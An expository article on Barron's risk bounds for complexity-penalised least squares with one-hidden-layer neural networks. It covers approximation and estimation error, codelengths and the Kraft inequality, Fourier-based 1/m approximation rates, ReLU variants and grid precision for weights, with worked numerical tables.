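# Risk bounds for complexity-penalised least squares with neural networks

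## The estimation problem and its two sources of error

Regression estimates a numerical response from a set of inputs, using finitely many noisy examples. Neural networks with one hidden layer are a common family of functions for this task. They are commonly fitted by least squares, which selects the function in the family with the smallest average squared error on the examples. Used alone, least squares leads to the largest network allowed, because a larger network can fit the examples more closely, including their noise. Complexity-penalised least squares adds a penalty for the size of the network. Beginning in 1989, the statistician Andrew Barron, later with several co-authors, proved upper bounds on the error of such estimates on new data. These risk bounds rely on a link between statistical accuracy and description length.

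### The regression model and its risk

The data are n pairs (X_1, Y_1), …, (X_n, Y_n), independent draws from one joint distribution. Each input X_i is a vector of d numbers and each response Y_i is a single number. The object of estimation is the target function

f*(x) = E[Y | X = x],

the average response at input x. The remainder, Y − f*(X), is noise, with mean zero at every x. The target need not itself be a network, nor a member of any family with finitely many parameters.

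Some limits on the data are necessary. *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) assumes that inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d and responses in a known interval of length b. This covers functions observed without error and binary classification, where Y is 0 or 1 and f*(x) is the probability of class 1 at x. *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks* (Klusowski and Barron, 2016) still assumes a bounded target but allows unbounded noise with tails no heavier than exponential, such as Gaussian noise.

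An estimate f̂ is a function computed from the n pairs. Its squared distance from the target is

‖f̂ − f*‖² = ∫ (f̂(x) − f*(x))² P(dx),

where P is the distribution of the inputs, so that errors count most where inputs are common. The risk is the expectation of this distance over training samples, E‖f̂ − f*‖². It differs from the expected error in predicting a new response only by the noise, since for any fixed function f

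E(Y − f(X))² = E(Y − f*(X))² + ‖f − f*‖².

The first term on the right is the variance of the noise, which no estimate can remove.

For a function fixed in advance, the average squared error on the n examples is an unbiased estimate of the left-hand side. For f̂ it is too low, because f̂ was chosen using the same examples and partly fits their noise, which will not recur in new data. Statisticians call this downward bias optimism. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) defines it as the expected squared error on a fresh pair minus the expected squared error on a training pair.

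*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) derives an exact formula for the gap in linear regression. Suppose the response is a linear function of p Gaussian features plus noise of variance σ², and least squares fits the p coefficients to n training points. The expected training error is σ²(1 − p/n), the expected error on a new pair is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), and the optimism is the difference. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, 20 features give a training error of 0.80 and an error on new data of 1.25; 50 features give 0.50 and 2.02, and 90 features give 0.10 and 11. Choosing the fit with the lowest training error would therefore select the worst of the three. Any model that passes through every training point has zero training error, however it behaves between the points. Patil and colleagues note that the classical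 count of degrees of freedom is n for every such model.

### The network and its two errors

A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

f_m(x) = Σ_{k=1}^{m} c_k φ(a_k·x + b_k).

Unit k forms a weighted sum a_k·x of the d inputs, adds a shift b_k and applies a fixed activation function φ. The network multiplies the result by an outer weight c_k and adds up the units. Common choices of φ are the step function, smooth S-shaped functions known as sigmoids, and the ramp max(0, z), better known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU. Thus m counts hidden units and d counts input coordinates. Each unit has d internal weights, one shift and one outer weight, which makes m(d + 2) parameters in all, or 60 for five units and ten inputs. Barron's 1994 version has an additional constant term. (It also has N for the sample size and n for the number of units.)

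The internal weights distinguish this model from regression on polynomials or other fixed terms. The functions x ↦ φ(a·x + b), over all permitted a and b, form an infinite dictionary, and fitting a network means choosing m entries from it as well as their coefficients.

Let f_m be the network of size m closest to f*. The squared distance ‖f_m − f*‖² is the approximation error. It does not depend on the sample, and it cannot rise as m grows, since setting a larger network's extra outer weights to zero gives the smaller network. For a broad class of targets, it is at most a constant divided by m in any input dimension. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes this rate as the starting point for deeper networks. Estimation error is the further error from having to choose a network of size m using n noisy examples. It grows with m because a larger network has more parameters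 to choose.

Both errors can be calculated in a one-dimensional example. Let the target be f*(x) = x, with inputs uniform on [0, 1], noise of variance 1 and n = 1,000 examples. The network has m step units with jumps fixed at 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on, so only the outer weights are fitted. It is therefore a step function with m levels, and least squares sets each level to the average response in its subinterval. The approximation error is 1/(12m²). Each level is an average over about n/m examples, so the estimation error is about m/n.

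| Units m | Approximation error | Estimation error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Five or six units are best here. The best number would rise with more data and fall with more noise. This example is easier than the general problem because the approximation error for a straight line in one dimension falls faster than 1/m, and because the positions of the jumps do not have to be estimated.

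The number of units is also an incomplete measure of what a network can express. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (2026) gives a range of models with equally good worst-case rates, from networks that grow while their weights stay small to a fixed architecture whose weights grow in magnitude or precision. A complexity penalty therefore needs to account for the size and precision of the weights, as description length does.

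### The penalised criterion and the form of the guarantee

Nobody can draw up such a table in practice, because the approximation error depends on the unknown target. The choice of m has to come from the data. For each m let f̂_m be the least squares fit among networks of size m, and choose the m that minimises

(1/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i − f̂_m(X_i))² + pen(m)/n.

As m grows, the training error falls and increasingly underestimates the prediction error, so the penalty pen(m) rises to compensate. More generally, the penalty pen(f) can depend on the individual function, for instance on the size of its weights, and the minimisation then runs over all candidate functions at once.

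The theorems about this estimator have the form

E‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ C min_m { ‖f_m − f*‖² + pen(m)/n },

with a constant C that depends on neither n nor the number of units. For every m, add the approximation error to the penalty per example, and take the smallest sum. The m that attains it depends on f*, so the statistician does not know it, yet the risk of the estimate is within a factor C of that smallest sum. Barron named the minimum the index of resolvability.

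The bound then depends on how small the penalty can be while the inequality still holds. Cheang and Barron (2001), in *Penalized least squares, model selection, convex hull classes and neural nets*, use a penalty proportional to the number of parameters times log n. Akaike's criterion, a well-known rule for choosing models, omits the logarithm, and they point out that the inequality then does not hold in general for models with nonlinear parameters, such as neural networks. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation uses a larger penalty, of the order of the square root of (parameters × log n)/n per example. With 60 parameters, 10,000 examples and all constants set to 1, that is 0.24, compared with 0.055 without the square root.

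The constant C also matters because it multiplies the approximation error as well as the penalty. This has little effect if the approximation error tends to zero. But if even arbitrarily large networks cannot approximate the target closely, a multiple of a fixed error remains in the bound however much data there is. Cheang and Barron handle this case by bounding only the excess error over the best function in a convex class that contains the networks, so the constant multiplies a quantity that vanishes as m grows.

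### Codelengths and the Kraft inequality

Barron's way of finding a valid penalty was to ask how long a description of each candidate function has to be. A codelength is a number L(f) attached to each candidate f in a finite or countable list, subject to the Kraft inequality

Σ_f exp(−L(f)) ≤ 1.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The inequality comes from coding theory. Suppose each candidate has a binary codeword and no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where each codeword ends in a long string. Such a code with lengths ℓ(f) in bits exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−ℓ(f)) is at most 1. For example, four candidates could have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, or 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 2.08 nats, and the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Because the sum is already 1, a fifth candidate can be added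 only if one of the four gets a longer codeword. The theory needs only the lengths, not an actual code, and the lengths need not be whole numbers of bits.

The terms exp(−L(f)) can also serve as prior probabilities, since they are positive and sum to at most 1. A codelength of L nats corresponds to a prior probability of exp(−L), so the four candidates above have priors 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The statistician must fix these probabilities before seeing the responses, but doesn't have to believe them. If they could be chosen afterwards, the best-fitting function could always be given probability 1 and length zero.

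An infinite list also works if the lengths grow fast enough. Barron suggests L(m) = 2 log(1 + m) for describing the number of hidden units, m. The sum over m of 1/(1 + m)² is about 0.64, so the inequality holds, and describing a network size of 10 takes 4.8 nats. If L(m) is a valid codelength for the sizes, and L(f | m) is valid for the functions of each size, then L(m) + L(f | m) is valid for the whole collection.

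The raw length of a computer file does not qualify, because the 2^L binary strings of length L each contribute 2^(−L), so every length contributes 1 and the total is infinite. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), which applies the inequality to large language models, fixes this by lengthening an L-bit description to L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits. This adds about 14 bits to a 100-bit description.

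### Covers and the cost of precision

Networks with real-valued weights form a continuum. They cannot all have finite codelengths that satisfy the Kraft inequality, because a sum of uncountably many positive terms is infinite. One remedy is to encode an approximation to each network, chosen from an epsilon-cover. An epsilon-cover of a class is a set of functions such that every function in the class lies within epsilon of one of them.

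The ten points 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 form a 0.05-cover of the interval [0, 1]. Giving each point the same codelength, log 10 = 2.30 nats, satisfies the Kraft inequality with equality. In general, each element of a cover with N elements can have codelength log N, the log-cardinality of the cover. For the smallest possible cover, this is the metric entropy of the class. Increasing the precision tenfold, to 0.005, takes 100 points and 4.61 nats, only 2.30 nats more, whereas locating a point in a ten-dimensional cube to within 0.05 in every coordinate takes 10^10 grid points, or 23 nats.

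If small changes in the parameters make only small changes in the function, a grid of parameters gives a cover of the functions. For the lines x ↦ cx with slope c in [0, 1] and inputs in [−1, 1], changing c by 0.05 changes cx by at most 0.05, so the ten grid points for c give a 0.05-cover of these lines. Barron lays a similar grid over a network's internal and outer weights and sets the penalty to a constant multiple of the resulting codelength. This is a form of Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which is to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data.

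The best grid spacing depends on the sample size n. In *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008) use about log(1/δ) nats to describe each parameter to precision δ, and they put the best δ at order 1/√n or 1/n, depending on how smoothly the likelihood of the data varies with the parameters. With 10,000 examples, that is 4.6 or 9.2 nats per parameter, or roughly 280 or 550 nats for the network with 60 parameters. In both cases, describing a network of m units takes on the order of m d log n nats. For targets whose approximation error falls like 1/m, the best choice of m then gives a risk bound of order √(d log n / n).

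## How well m hidden units can approximate a function

### Variation with respect to a dictionary

A step unit has output 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. The straight line f(x) = x on [0, 1] is an average of such units, because

x = ∫₀¹ 1{x ≥ t} dt,

where 1{x ≥ t} equals 1 if x is at least t and 0 otherwise. At x = 0.3, for instance, 30 per cent of the thresholds lie below x, so the average output is 0.3. The total weight on the units is 1. The steeper line 5x needs a total weight of 5, and a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 needs 2.

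Klusowski and Barron define the variation V of a function f as the limit, as δ goes to zero, of the smallest total absolute outer weight among finite combinations of dictionary elements within distance δ of f. Variation does not measure the number of units needed, since the straight line requires infinitely many steps but has variation 1, the same as a single step. It depends on the dictionary, and doubling the height of every element halves the variation. The dictionaries below have elements no larger than 1 in absolute value, except where stated.

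### The 1/m rate by random sampling

A function of variation V has an approximation by m units with squared error at most V²/m. To prove this, write f as a combination Σ c_k h_k of dictionary elements with Σ|c_k| = V. The sum may have far more than m terms. Draw one term at random, choosing term k with probability |c_k|/V, and let s_k be the sign of c_k. The random function V s_k h_k has mean

Σ_k (|c_k|/V) · V s_k h_k(x) = Σ_k c_k h_k(x) = f(x).

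Now make m independent draws and average them:

f_m(x) = (V/m) Σ_{j=1}^{m} s_j h_j(x).

This is a network with at most m distinct units, and every draw contributes an outer weight of V/m or −V/m. At each x its mean is f(x), and its variance is the variance of a single draw divided by m. A single draw never exceeds V in absolute value, so its variance is at most V² − f(x)². Averaging over the input distribution P gives

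E‖f_m − f‖² ≤ (V² − ‖f‖²)/m ≤ V²/m.

The expectation is over the random choice of units and involves no data. Since the average error is at most V²/m, at least one set of m units has an error of V²/m or less. When f is only a limit of finite combinations, the same argument applies to a finite combination within δ of f, for arbitrarily small δ. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, credits the argument to Maurey.

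For V = 1 the bound gives these values:

| Units m | Bound on squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With V = 5 every squared error is 25 times larger, and a bound of 0.01 takes 2,500 units instead of 100.

The input dimension appears nowhere in the proof, which uses only the total weight and the height of the units. But the proof does not produce a usable network, because the sampling probabilities depend on the unknown target. (Lee Jones showed that choosing the units greedily, one at a time, attains the same rate.)

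Random sampling can also give a larger error than necessary, because it leaves gaps and clusters that even spacing avoids. For the straight line, m random thresholds give an average squared error of 1/(6m), or 0.017 for ten units, while ten evenly spaced thresholds give 0.0008, by the earlier formula 1/(12m²). The improvement in the exponent of m from such stratified sampling shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

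### From Fourier magnitudes to step units

It is rarely easy to find the variation of a function given by a formula. Barron's contribution was a sufficient condition in terms of the function's Fourier transform. Suppose that on the cube [−1, 1]^d

f(x) = ∫ e^{iω·x} f̃(ω) dω,

so that f is a superposition of waves. The vector ω is the frequency of a wave, and |f̃(ω)| is its magnitude. Write |ω|₁ for the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of ω, and define

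C_f = ∫ |ω|₁ |f̃(ω)| dω.

Each wave therefore contributes to C_f in proportion to its magnitude times its frequency, so rapid oscillations add more than slow ones of the same magnitude. The representation has to hold only inside the cube, so f can be extended to the rest of space in any way. Different extensions give different values of C_f, and Barron left open how to find the one with the smallest C_f.

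A finite C_f implies a finite variation for step units, because each wave is a one-dimensional function. Since f is real, its waves have the form cos(ω·x + θ). Let z = ω·x/|ω|₁, which stays between −1 and 1 as x ranges over the cube. The wave becomes g(z) = cos(|ω|₁z + θ), whose slope never exceeds |ω|₁. For z between 0 and 1,

g(z) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(t) 1{z ≥ t} dt.

This is the same formula as for the straight line, except that the step at t now has weight g′(t). The total weight is at most |ω|₁. Steps facing the other way cover negative z with the same bound, so the total weight for the whole wave is at most 2|ω|₁. Each step is a valid hidden unit with internal weights ω/|ω|₁. Adding up the waves, weighted by their magnitudes, shows that f − f(0) has variation at most 2C_f.

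The sampling bound then gives Barron's theorem: for every m and every probability distribution on the cube, some network of m units and a constant term has squared error at most (2C_f)²/m. A note added in proof removes the factor of 4. Lowering each step by 1/2 gives units with values −1/2 and 1/2, and the network's constant term absorbs the change. The total weight is still 2C_f but the units are half as high, so the bound becomes

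‖f_m − f‖² ≤ C_f²/m.

The theorem holds for any sigmoid, not only for steps, because a sigmoid with large internal weights is close to a step. The weights have to grow with the network for this approximation to be good enough. For the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), Barron shows that a steepness of order √m log m, about 46 for 100 units, preserves the 1/m rate. The weights will need to be bounded later, when each unit must have a description of finite length.

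### Why a fixed basis does worse

Classical methods such as polynomial or trigonometric regression choose m basis functions in advance and fit only their coefficients. Barron proved that no such choice can match the network rate over the whole class of functions with C_f ≤ C, once the dimension exceeds two. Whatever the m basis functions are, some function in the class has squared distance at least

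κ² (C/d)² (1/m)^(2/d)

from all their linear combinations, where κ is a universal constant and inputs are uniform on a cube. Here m counts basis functions. (Barron states the result for the unsquared distance, as κ(C/d)(1/m)^(1/d). The summary in Barron's 1994 paper has the factor C/d without the square, but the power of m is the same.) In ten dimensions the exponent 2/d is 0.2, so dividing this bound by ten takes 100,000 times as many basis functions. The network bound falls by the same factor with ten times as many units.

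The proof uses the functions cos(πk·x) on the cube [−1, 1]^d, where k is a vector of non-negative integers. These waves are mutually orthogonal, and very many of them have low frequency. With ten inputs, there are 3,002 non-constant waves for which the coordinates of k add up to at most 5. If these waves are scaled to unit length and projected onto the space spanned by any 1,501 basis functions, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most 1,501, the dimension of that space, so they average at most one half. At least one wave therefore has half or more of its squared length outside the space.

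If we scale that wave so that C_f = C, the error is at least C²/987. The network bound for 1,501 units is C²/1,501, which is only moderately better. If the coordinates of k can sum to as much as 10, there are 184,755 waves. A fixed basis of 92,377 functions then has a worst-case error of at least C²/3,948, while the bound for a network with as many units is C²/92,377. This basis has about 60 times as many functions as the earlier one, but the lower bound on its error is only four times smaller.

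Networks avoid the problem because each wave varies in a single direction. Once the target is known to be the wave with a particular k, every hidden unit can have its internal weights along k, which makes the task one-dimensional. A fixed basis has to accommodate all the waves at once. This difference explains both the advantage of adapting the internal weights and the limits of the result. A well-chosen fixed basis can be excellent for a particular target, and in one or two dimensions the lower bound leaves room for a fixed basis to match the 1/m rate.

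*Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) extends this limitation to kernel methods, which fit linear combinations of functions that the kernel determines in advance. The result covers some neural tangent kernels, which describe very wide networks whose internal weights hardly change during training. A network trained in that regime would lose the advantage that Barron's theorem offers.

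How much the network architecture contributes to the dimension-free exponent is disputed. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, attribute the exponent to severe restrictions on the functions being approximated. Using metric entropy to compare function classes, they estimate that the class with a bounded first Fourier moment is about as small as the class with d/2 + 1 square-integrable derivatives, or six derivatives for ten inputs. Polynomials approximate that smooth class at a comparable rate, so in their view networks have no general advantage over older methods.

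However, requiring C_f to be finite differs from the usual requirement on the number of derivatives. Barron shows that roughly d/2 + 2 continuous derivatives are enough to make C_f finite on a bounded set, but not necessary. Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, gives an example with far fewer than d/2 derivatives and identifies a different kind of smoothness that functions with finite C_f do have. So the two classes can be equally small without containing the same functions. Barron's lower bound still holds, so fixed bases approximate the class defined by C_f badly, whereas networks do not.

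### When the constant depends on dimension

The exponent of m in the bound C_f²/m does not depend on d, but C_f is a d-dimensional integral. If C_f grows exponentially with d, so does the number of units needed for a given accuracy. For this reason, *Approximation Rates for Metaplectic Neural Networks* (2026) treats the rate as explaining good high-dimensional performance only where the norm grows mildly with d or not at all.

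For some families of functions, C_f grows only moderately with the number of inputs d. A function that varies in only one direction, g(a·x), has C_f equal to |a|₁ times a one-dimensional integral, whatever the value of d. The Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2), where |x| is the Euclidean length of x, has a standard normal density as its Fourier magnitude, so C_f = d√(2/π), about 0.8d. More generally, Barron bounds C_f for positive definite functions, the kind used as covariance functions, using only their value and second derivatives at the origin. This bound is typically of order d for inputs in the cube. A weighted sum of functions with moderate C_f also has moderate C_f if the weights are moderate.

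Products show how quickly this can change. Let f(x) = g(x₁)g(x₂)⋯g(x_d), and for the single factor g let a be the integral of its Fourier magnitude and c the integral of magnitude times frequency. Substituting the product into the definition gives

C_f = d c a^(d−1).

The number a is at least the largest value of |g|, and exceeds it when the waves in g partly cancel. The Gaussian has a = 1, so its constant grows only linearly. The table compares a = 1 with a = 1.5, taking c = 1 in both cases, and gives the number of hidden units m needed for C_f²/m to reach 0.01.

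| Inputs d | C_f for a = 1 | Units | C_f for a = 1.5 | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 25 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 384 | 15 million |
| 20 | 20 | 40,000 | 44,000 | 200 billion |

Radial functions, which depend only on the distance from the origin, have a similar problem. In polar coordinates the integral for C_f contains the factor r^d, where r is the length of the frequency vector, and Barron concludes that C_f is typically exponentially large, with the Gaussian as an exception. Adding the squares x₁², …, x_d² as extra inputs fixes this, because a radial function depends only on their sum, which is a single direction in the enlarged input. The constant then comes from a one-dimensional integral. This helps only if the statistician suspects that the target is roughly radial.

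C_f gives only an upper bound on the variation, so a function with a large C_f may still be easy for a network to approximate. For example, the majority function on d binary inputs, which is 1 when more than half of them are 1, has variation 1 because one step unit computes it exactly. Yet Barron cites a result that the sum of its Fourier magnitudes grows faster than any polynomial in d, and the corresponding C_f grows at least as fast. By contrast, a Boolean function given by a decision tree with T nodes has C_f at most πTd. The sampling bound depends on the variation, and C_f is a convenient way to bound the variation when the Fourier transform is well behaved.

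### ReLU units need a second moment

For ReLU units the argument is the same with one more derivative. Write (z − t)₊ for the ramp max(0, z − t). For a wave g(z) with z between 0 and 1,

g(z) = g(0) + g′(0)z + ∫₀¹ g″(t)(z − t)₊ dt.

The weight on each ramp is now the second derivative of the wave, which can be as large as |ω|₁². The relevant quantity is accordingly the second moment,

v_{f,2} = ∫ |ω|₁² |f̃(ω)| dω.

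Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Approximation by Combinations of ReLU and Squared ReLU Ridge Functions*, use an identity of this kind to show that f minus its linear part f(0) + ∇f(0)·x has variation at most 2v_{f,2} with respect to ramps. The network includes the linear part as a separate term. Sampling then gives a squared error of at most 4v_{f,2}²/m. Using squared ramps requires a third moment and subtracting a quadratic part.

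The stronger condition can make the bound much larger. For the Gaussian with ten inputs, C_f is about 8 and v_{f,2} is about 67, so the bound is roughly 64/m with step units and 18,000/m with ReLU units. Both are upper bounds, and the true errors may be much closer together.

Some strengthening is still unavoidable. Schavemaker cites an earlier proof that a finite first moment does not guarantee a representation by ReLU units with finite total weight. The difference of two steep ramps, τ(z)₊ − τ(z − 1/τ)₊, approximates a step, but its total weight, 2τ, grows without limit as the slope τ increases. Functions with finite ReLU variation can also fail Barron's condition. A finite ReLU network has finite variation, but it has kinks, as *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* points out. Its C_f is therefore infinite, because every function with finite C_f is continuously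 differentiable.

The stronger condition allows the internal weights to stay bounded. Klusowski and Barron need only ramps (a·x − t)₊ with |a|₁ = 1 and t between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of units, while sigmoids that approximate steps must become steeper as m grows. Changing each coordinate of a by at most ε changes a ramp's output by at most dε anywhere in the cube, whereas a step's output can jump from 0 to 1 after an arbitrarily small change in its weights.

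## Why describing one hidden unit costs about d log n

### A grid over the weights of one unit

If a unit's activation function has bounded slope, a grid of weights gives a cover of the functions the unit can compute. Suppose the unit has d internal weights a, with |a|₁ ≤ τ, and the slope is at most 1. Changing a to a′ then changes the output by at most |a − a′|₁ at every input in the cube [−1, 1]^d. So a set of weight vectors gives an ε-cover of the functions if every permitted a is within ℓ₁ distance ε of some vector in the set.

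A grid with spacing ε/d in each coordinate is such a set. Rounding every coordinate towards zero moves it by less than ε/d, so the d movements add up to less than ε, and the rounded vector still satisfies |a|₁ ≤ τ. Barron counts the grid points by comparing volumes. The grid divides space into small cubes of side ε/d. Those that touch the region |a|₁ ≤ τ all lie inside the slightly larger region |a|₁ ≤ τ + ε, which has volume (2(τ + ε))^d/d!. Dividing by the volume of one small cube shows that their number is at most

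(2d(τ + ε)/ε)^d / d! ≤ (2e(τ + ε)/ε)^d,

because d! is at least (d/e)^d. The log-cardinality is therefore at most d log(2e(τ + ε)/ε), or d times the logarithm of a constant over ε. With ten inputs, τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 63 nats.

The limit on |a|₁ shortens the description. A grid with the same spacing over the whole cube [−τ, τ]^d would take 76 nats with ten inputs, and 990 nats instead of 631 with 100 inputs. Without the d! in the denominator, each weight would take log(d/ε) nats rather than log(1/ε), up to constants.

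Every cover of the weights needs at least (τ/ε)^d points, because the vectors within ε of a given point fill at most a fraction (ε/τ)^d of the region's volume. The logarithm of this lower bound is 46 nats in the example. The functions themselves sometimes have smaller covers. Klusowski and Barron use one whose log-cardinality grows with log d instead of d, but has an extra factor of 1/ε².

The length of a unit's description grows only with the logarithm of the number of grid points, because the description has to identify just one of them. In the example, the grid has up to 10^27 points, and identifying one takes 63 nats. A fixed basis built from the cover has to contain every function in it. *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025) shows that the functions in an ε-cover of a single unit, used as such a basis, approximate every network with total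 outer weight 1 to within ε.

### How fine the grid should be

Making the grid ten times finer adds 2.3 nats to the description of each weight. It also brings the nearest grid function closer to the intended one, but beyond a certain point the noise in the data hides the improvement. For example, a slope estimated from n examples with noise of variance 1 is typically off by about 1/√n. With 10,000 examples that is 0.01, so decimal places beyond the second mostly reflect noise.

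The best spacing follows from a short calculation. Suppose that rounding to precision ε increases the error by Kε^r for some constants K and r. The total to minimise is then

Kε^r + (d/n) log(1/ε).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ε^r = d/(rKn), so the description length of each weight is log(1/ε) = (1/r) log(rKn/d). If the error grows in proportion to ε (r = 1), the best precision is of order 1/n and the description length of d weights is about d log n. If the error grows like ε² (r = 2), the best precision is of order 1/√n and the description length is about (d/2) log n. The table shows both cases for ten inputs, 10,000 examples and K = τ = 1.

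| Precision ε | Codelength in nats | Codelength/n | Codelength/n + ε | Codelength/n + ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 | 0.0041 | 0.104 | 0.0141 |
| 0.03 | 52 | 0.0052 | 0.035 | 0.0061 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 0.0063 | 0.016 | 0.0064 |
| 0.001 | 86 | 0.0086 | 0.0096 | 0.0086 |
| 0.0001 | 109 | 0.0109 | 0.0110 | 0.0109 |

The minimum lies near 0.001 in the linear case and near 0.02 in the quadratic case. These values are somewhat coarser than 1/n and 1/√n because the formula contains d/n instead of 1/n.

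Which case applies depends on what the rounding must preserve. Suppose a grid function g replaces a candidate f, and the two differ by at most ε everywhere. On one example, the squared error changes by

(Y − g)² − (Y − f)² = (f − g)(2Y − f − g).

The first factor is at most ε. The second is about twice the residual Y − f, which does not shrink as n grows because Y contains noise. The total change over the sample can therefore be of order nε, so a precision of 1/n keeps it bounded for any candidate and any data.

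The coarser precision suffices when these linear effects cancel. At a minimum of the training error inside the permitted region, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero. If the error also has bounded second derivatives, moving the weights by ε changes the error by order ε² per example, so a precision of 1/√n keeps the total change over n examples bounded. This is the smoother of the two cases that Barron and colleagues distinguish. The second-order argument can fail for ReLU units, because the training error can have a kink wherever a unit's threshold crosses a data point.

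The coarser precision is also enough for squared distance from the target, if a factor of 2 in the bound is acceptable. If g is within ε of f, then ‖g − f*‖² ≤ 2‖f − f*‖² + 2ε², so the rounding error appears only in the 2ε² term.

### From one unit to the network

Barron's 1994 paper uses two lemmas to extend the grid to a network of m units and a constant term c₀. The internal weights satisfy |a_k|₁ ≤ τ and the shifts satisfy |b_k| ≤ τ. The absolute values of the outer weights sum to at most C, with C ≥ 1, and c₀ lies in an interval of length b + 2C, where b is the length of the known range of the responses. The activation function φ has absolute value and slope at most v, with v ≥ 1.

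The grid has spacing ε/d for each coordinate of a_k, ε for b_k, Cε/m for c_k and Cε for c₀. Rounding to the grid therefore moves each a_k by at most ε, summed over its coordinates, and each b_k by at most ε. It moves the outer weights by at most Cε in total, however many units there are.

The first lemma turns these parameter errors into a function error. Write z_k = a_k·x + b_k for the input to unit k, and mark the rounded quantities with a prime. The triangle inequality gives

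|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ |c₀ − c₀′| + Σ |c_k| |φ(z_k) − φ(z_k′)| + Σ |c_k − c_k′| |φ(z_k′)|.

The first term is at most Cε. In the second, each z_k moves by at most 2ε, so each φ(z_k) moves by at most 2vε, and the weighted sum is at most 2vCε. The third term is at most vCε. The total is at most 4vCε at every input in the cube. This bound does not grow with m, because the outer weights have a fixed total C.

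The second lemma counts the grid points. The bound from the single unit applies to each a_k, and the same volume argument applies to the m outer weights taken together, since they also have a bounded sum of absolute values. The shifts and the constant term each lie in an interval. Multiplying the counts gives at most

(2e(τ + ε)/ε)^(md) · (2(τ + ε)/ε)^m · (2e(1 + ε)/ε)^m · (b + 2 + ε)/ε.

The powers of 1/ε add up to md + m + m + 1 = m(d + 2) + 1, the number of parameters. For ε ≤ 1 and τ above a modest constant, the log-cardinality is at most

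(m(d + 2) + 1) log(2e(1 + τ)/ε).

Barron notes that some of these parameters are redundant. Requiring |a_k|₁ to equal τ, for instance, would remove one parameter per unit but would change only the constants.

To choose ε, let p be the number of parameters. Barron's penalty is λ times the log-cardinality, where λ is a constant such as 2b². The terms in the risk bound that depend on ε are then 2(4vCε)² for rounding and (λp/n) log(1/ε) for description, and their sum is smallest at

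ε = √(λp/n) / (8vC).

As an example of the quadratic case, take five units, ten inputs and 10,000 examples, with b = C = v = 1 and λ = 2. The activation function is a clipped ramp, equal to z between −1 and 1 and constant elsewhere. For this function, Barron allows internal weights up to τ = 2√m, or about 4.5, so that the units can approximate steps closely enough. The formula gives ε = 0.014, and the grid gives the following description lengths.

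| Parameters | Number | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Internal weights a_k | 50 | 374 |
| Shifts b_k | 5 | 32 |
| Outer weights c_k | 5 | 30 |
| Constant c₀ | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 61 | 441 |

The internal weights account for 85 per cent of the total, so a unit's description length depends mainly on the input dimension. Rounding to the grid moves the network by a squared distance of at most 0.003, which is small compared with the bound of C²/m = 0.2 on the approximation error.

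Describing a parameter takes 7.2 nats on average. Half the logarithm of n/d accounts for only 3.5 of these, and the rest comes from constants such as 2e and from the range of the weights. So at this sample size, (d/2) log n is a poor estimate of the nats needed to describe a unit in this grid, and d log n happens to be closer. The number of nats per parameter doesn't keep rising as units are added, because τ and the best ε both grow roughly like √m, so the growth cancels in τ/ε.

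The choice of ε affects the constant in the description length much more than the order. Barron's risk bound permits any ε down to the reciprocal of a polynomial in n, m, d and C, as long as the rounding error stays within the order of the approximation error or the penalty term. A precision of n^(−3) takes about 3 log n nats per parameter, which is three times as much as 1/n but still of order log n. With a precision of e^(−n), a single parameter would take n nats, and its penalty per example would no longer fall with the sample size. So with polynomial precision, and weights whose permitted size grows no faster than a polynomial in m, describing m units takes on the order of m d log n nats.

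### Step units and the observed points

The argument fails for step units because their slope is unbounded. The sup norm measures the largest difference between two functions over all inputs. With inputs in [0, 1], steps at 0.5 and 0.5001 differ by 1 in this norm, as much as steps at 0.1 and 0.9 do. No single function can be within 0.4 of two different steps at every input, so no finite set is a 0.4-cover of all steps in the sup norm.

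On most samples, however, the two close steps have the same outputs. If the inputs are uniform, a sample of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one between 0.5 and 0.5001. Cheang and Barron therefore cover the functions only at sample points. Their proof compares the n training examples with a second, hypothetical sample of the same size, so it needs a cover at 2n inputs. Networks with the same outputs at all 2n inputs count as one.

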